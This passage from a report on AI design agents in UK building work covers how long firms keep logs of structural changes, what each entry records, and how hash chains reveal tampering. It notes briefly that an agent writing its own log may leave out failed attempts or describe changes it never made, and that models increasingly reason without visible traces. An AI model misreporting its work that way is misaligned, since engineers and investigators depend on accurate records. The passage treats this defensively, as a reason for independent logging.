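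| Golden thread | As long as the higher-risk building is in use |

The EU and UK rules cover different things, and the AI Act does not generally bind a British firm working on a British building, so the two don't conflict. But a firm that adopted six months as its standard for keeping logs would lose the record very early. Suppose an agent enters the wrong load for a beam in a London block of flats on 1 March 2028, and the block is finished on 1 March 2030. The firm could delete the log on 1 September 2028, 18 months before the block is finished, even though residents could bring a claim until March 2045.

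If someone questions the load in 2038, ten years after the agent entered it, the golden thread should still show the figure of 20. An engineer can then work out that the floor needed 30. Losing the log doesn't relieve the firm that sealed the design of responsibility, but without it the firm will struggle to show that the software was at fault and recover some of the cost from the vendor.

Asking the AI again would not settle the question, because the vendor will probably have withdrawn that version by then, and even the same version might give a different answer. The AI Act's technical documentation, where it applies, describes how the vendor built and tested the system but does not record what the system did to a particular beam.

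In 2038, the log's main safety benefit is to people in other buildings. If the firm can tell from the log which version of the agent misread the drawing and how, it can search its other projects for the same mistake and strengthen those floors before they fail. Day notes that other safety-critical industries have notices and recalls for faults that affect many products, while design software has no such system. A vendor could warn firms about one version, but a design firm that had deleted its logs would not know which of its buildings to check.

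A firm should therefore keep the log of structural changes for at least 15 years after completion, and preferably for the life of the building. For a higher-risk building, the firm could add the log to the golden thread. The same 15-year period applies to a three-storey block of flats, but such a building has no golden thread, so its designer needs another arrangement, such as leaving a copy with the client.

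Claims under the 30-year period will rarely involve an AI agent, because the period covers homes finished before July 2022. But it shows that a legislature can extend liability after firms have thrown their records away. The designer of a block finished in 2005 might have deleted the files in 2012, a year after the old limit expired, and then found in 2022 that claims were possible until 2035. The Act gives defendants only limited protection. Settled claims stay closed, and a court must dismiss a revived claim if allowing it would breach the defendant's human rights.

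Firms have reasons not to keep everything. Conversations with an AI can contain personal data and clients' secrets, and data protection law limits how long a firm may keep personal data without good reason. A log can also be used against the firm that made it, but deleting it early would weaken one of the incentives for care discussed above. A sensible compromise is to keep the facts about each structural change and delete the rest of the conversation sooner.

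### What a useful entry contains

An entry has to make sense to someone who doesn't have the old software and can't ask anyone from the project. Here is an invented entry for the beam.

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | 1 March 2028, 14:05; entry 212 | What happened before and after |
| Model version | Exact names and versions of the language model, agent and design program | Whether other projects used the same version |
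| Prompt | "Update the level 2 beams for the new room layout" | Whether the engineer supplied the load or left it to the agent |
| Inputs | Drawing S-102, revision B, with a stored copy | Where the 20 came from |
| Tool calls | "Set beam load": beam 14, 20 kN/m; completed | What the agent told the program to do |
| Changed objects | Beam 14: load changed from 30 to 20 | Which parts of the building to inspect |
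| Checks run | Code check: passed. Comparison with agreed loads: not run | Which checks could have caught the error |
| Approver | Name, time, and the table shown on screen | Who accepted the change, and what they could see |

If the current drawing was revision C, an investigator could explain the mistake almost completely from this entry. The agent used an old drawing, the code check accepted the result because the beam was strong enough for a load of 20, and nobody compared that load with the agreed list. Without the revision letter, the investigator would know only that the agent had read drawing S-102.

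Two of the fields are easy to leave incomplete. The list of checks should include any required checks that nobody ran, because a list of passes alone can look reassuring. The approver's name should be stored with a copy of what they saw on the screen, because a request to "update 60 beams" would not have shown them the loads.

Few vendors name their language model, so a firm may have to make disclosure a condition of buying the software. Otherwise it should record the product's version and the exact time, so that the vendor could look up the model later if it still has its own records.

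The program that carries out the tool calls should write the log. If the agent writes its own account afterwards, it may leave out a failed attempt or describe a change it never made. Firms may also want to store the agent's written reasoning, but this cannot prove how the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

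Storage is a minor obstacle. If each entry is 5 kilobytes, a project with 10,000 entries needs 50 megabytes, plus one copy of each source document. Keeping the files readable takes more effort. Plain text will probably still open in 2043, but a design model may need a program that nobody sells any more, so each entry should include the old and new values as text.

The March 2026 draft of ISO 19650-1, the BIM standard, does not mention AI agents, so it doesn't help firms with this. Day argues that it is still written for information produced by people who can be held accountable, and that disputes will arise where nobody can say who made a decision. The draft may change before it becomes final, but clients can already add these fields to the information they require from designers under the existing ISO 19650 process.

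The signed proofs that Day proposes would make it easier to find out years later which limits the software had applied, but they would not show why the load was 20.

### Three entries in a hash chain

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since. Someone who discovers the error in 2038 might be tempted to replace the 20 with 30, but a hash chain would make the change visible.

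A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a different one. In a chain, the program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n.

A simplified version calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the load in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. In this example, the starting fingerprint is 100 and the log records loads of 30, 20 and 30 for three beams.

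- Entry 1: 7 × 100 + 30 = 730, so the fingerprint is 730.
- Entry 2: 7 × 730 + 20 = 5,130, so the fingerprint is 130.
- Entry 3: 7 × 130 + 30 = 940, so the fingerprint is 940.

If someone changes the 20 in entry 2 to 30, repeating the calculation gives 7 × 730 + 30 = 5,140, or 140, which does not match the stored 130. If they also change the 130 to 140, entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 140 + 30 = 1,010, which gives 010 instead of 940.

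| Entry | Original load | Original fingerprint | Altered load | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 730 | 30 | 730 |
| 2 | 20 | 130 | 30 | 140 |
| 3 | 30 | 940 | 30 | 010 |

The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a load of 1,020 in entry 2 would give the same fingerprint as 20. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

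A person who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint and produce a consistent new chain, so the firm has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else. It could send the 940 to the client and the insurer when it releases the drawings for construction. A log that ends in 010 would then not match their copies. Their copies would also reveal whether someone had cut entries off the end, which the chain alone would not show.

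The chain protects only what the software recorded. Suppose the agent changed the second beam through another server that keeps no log. The chain would contain only the two loads of 30, with fingerprints of 730 and 140. Both would be correct, and nothing would show that an entry was missing. Numbering the entries would not help, because the missing change would never have received a number.

The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If a faulty program had put 20 in the model but written 30 in the log, the fingerprints would have been 730, 140 and 010, the same as in the altered log. This time the client's copy would also show 010, so the false entry would pass every test.

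To find these errors, someone has to compare the log with the design model. A program can list every object that differs between the versions from before and after the agent's work, then look for a matching log entry for each. It would find that the second beam's load had changed to 20 with no entry, or with an entry of 30. The firm should run this comparison before it releases the design, while both versions are easy to open and the beam hasn't been built.
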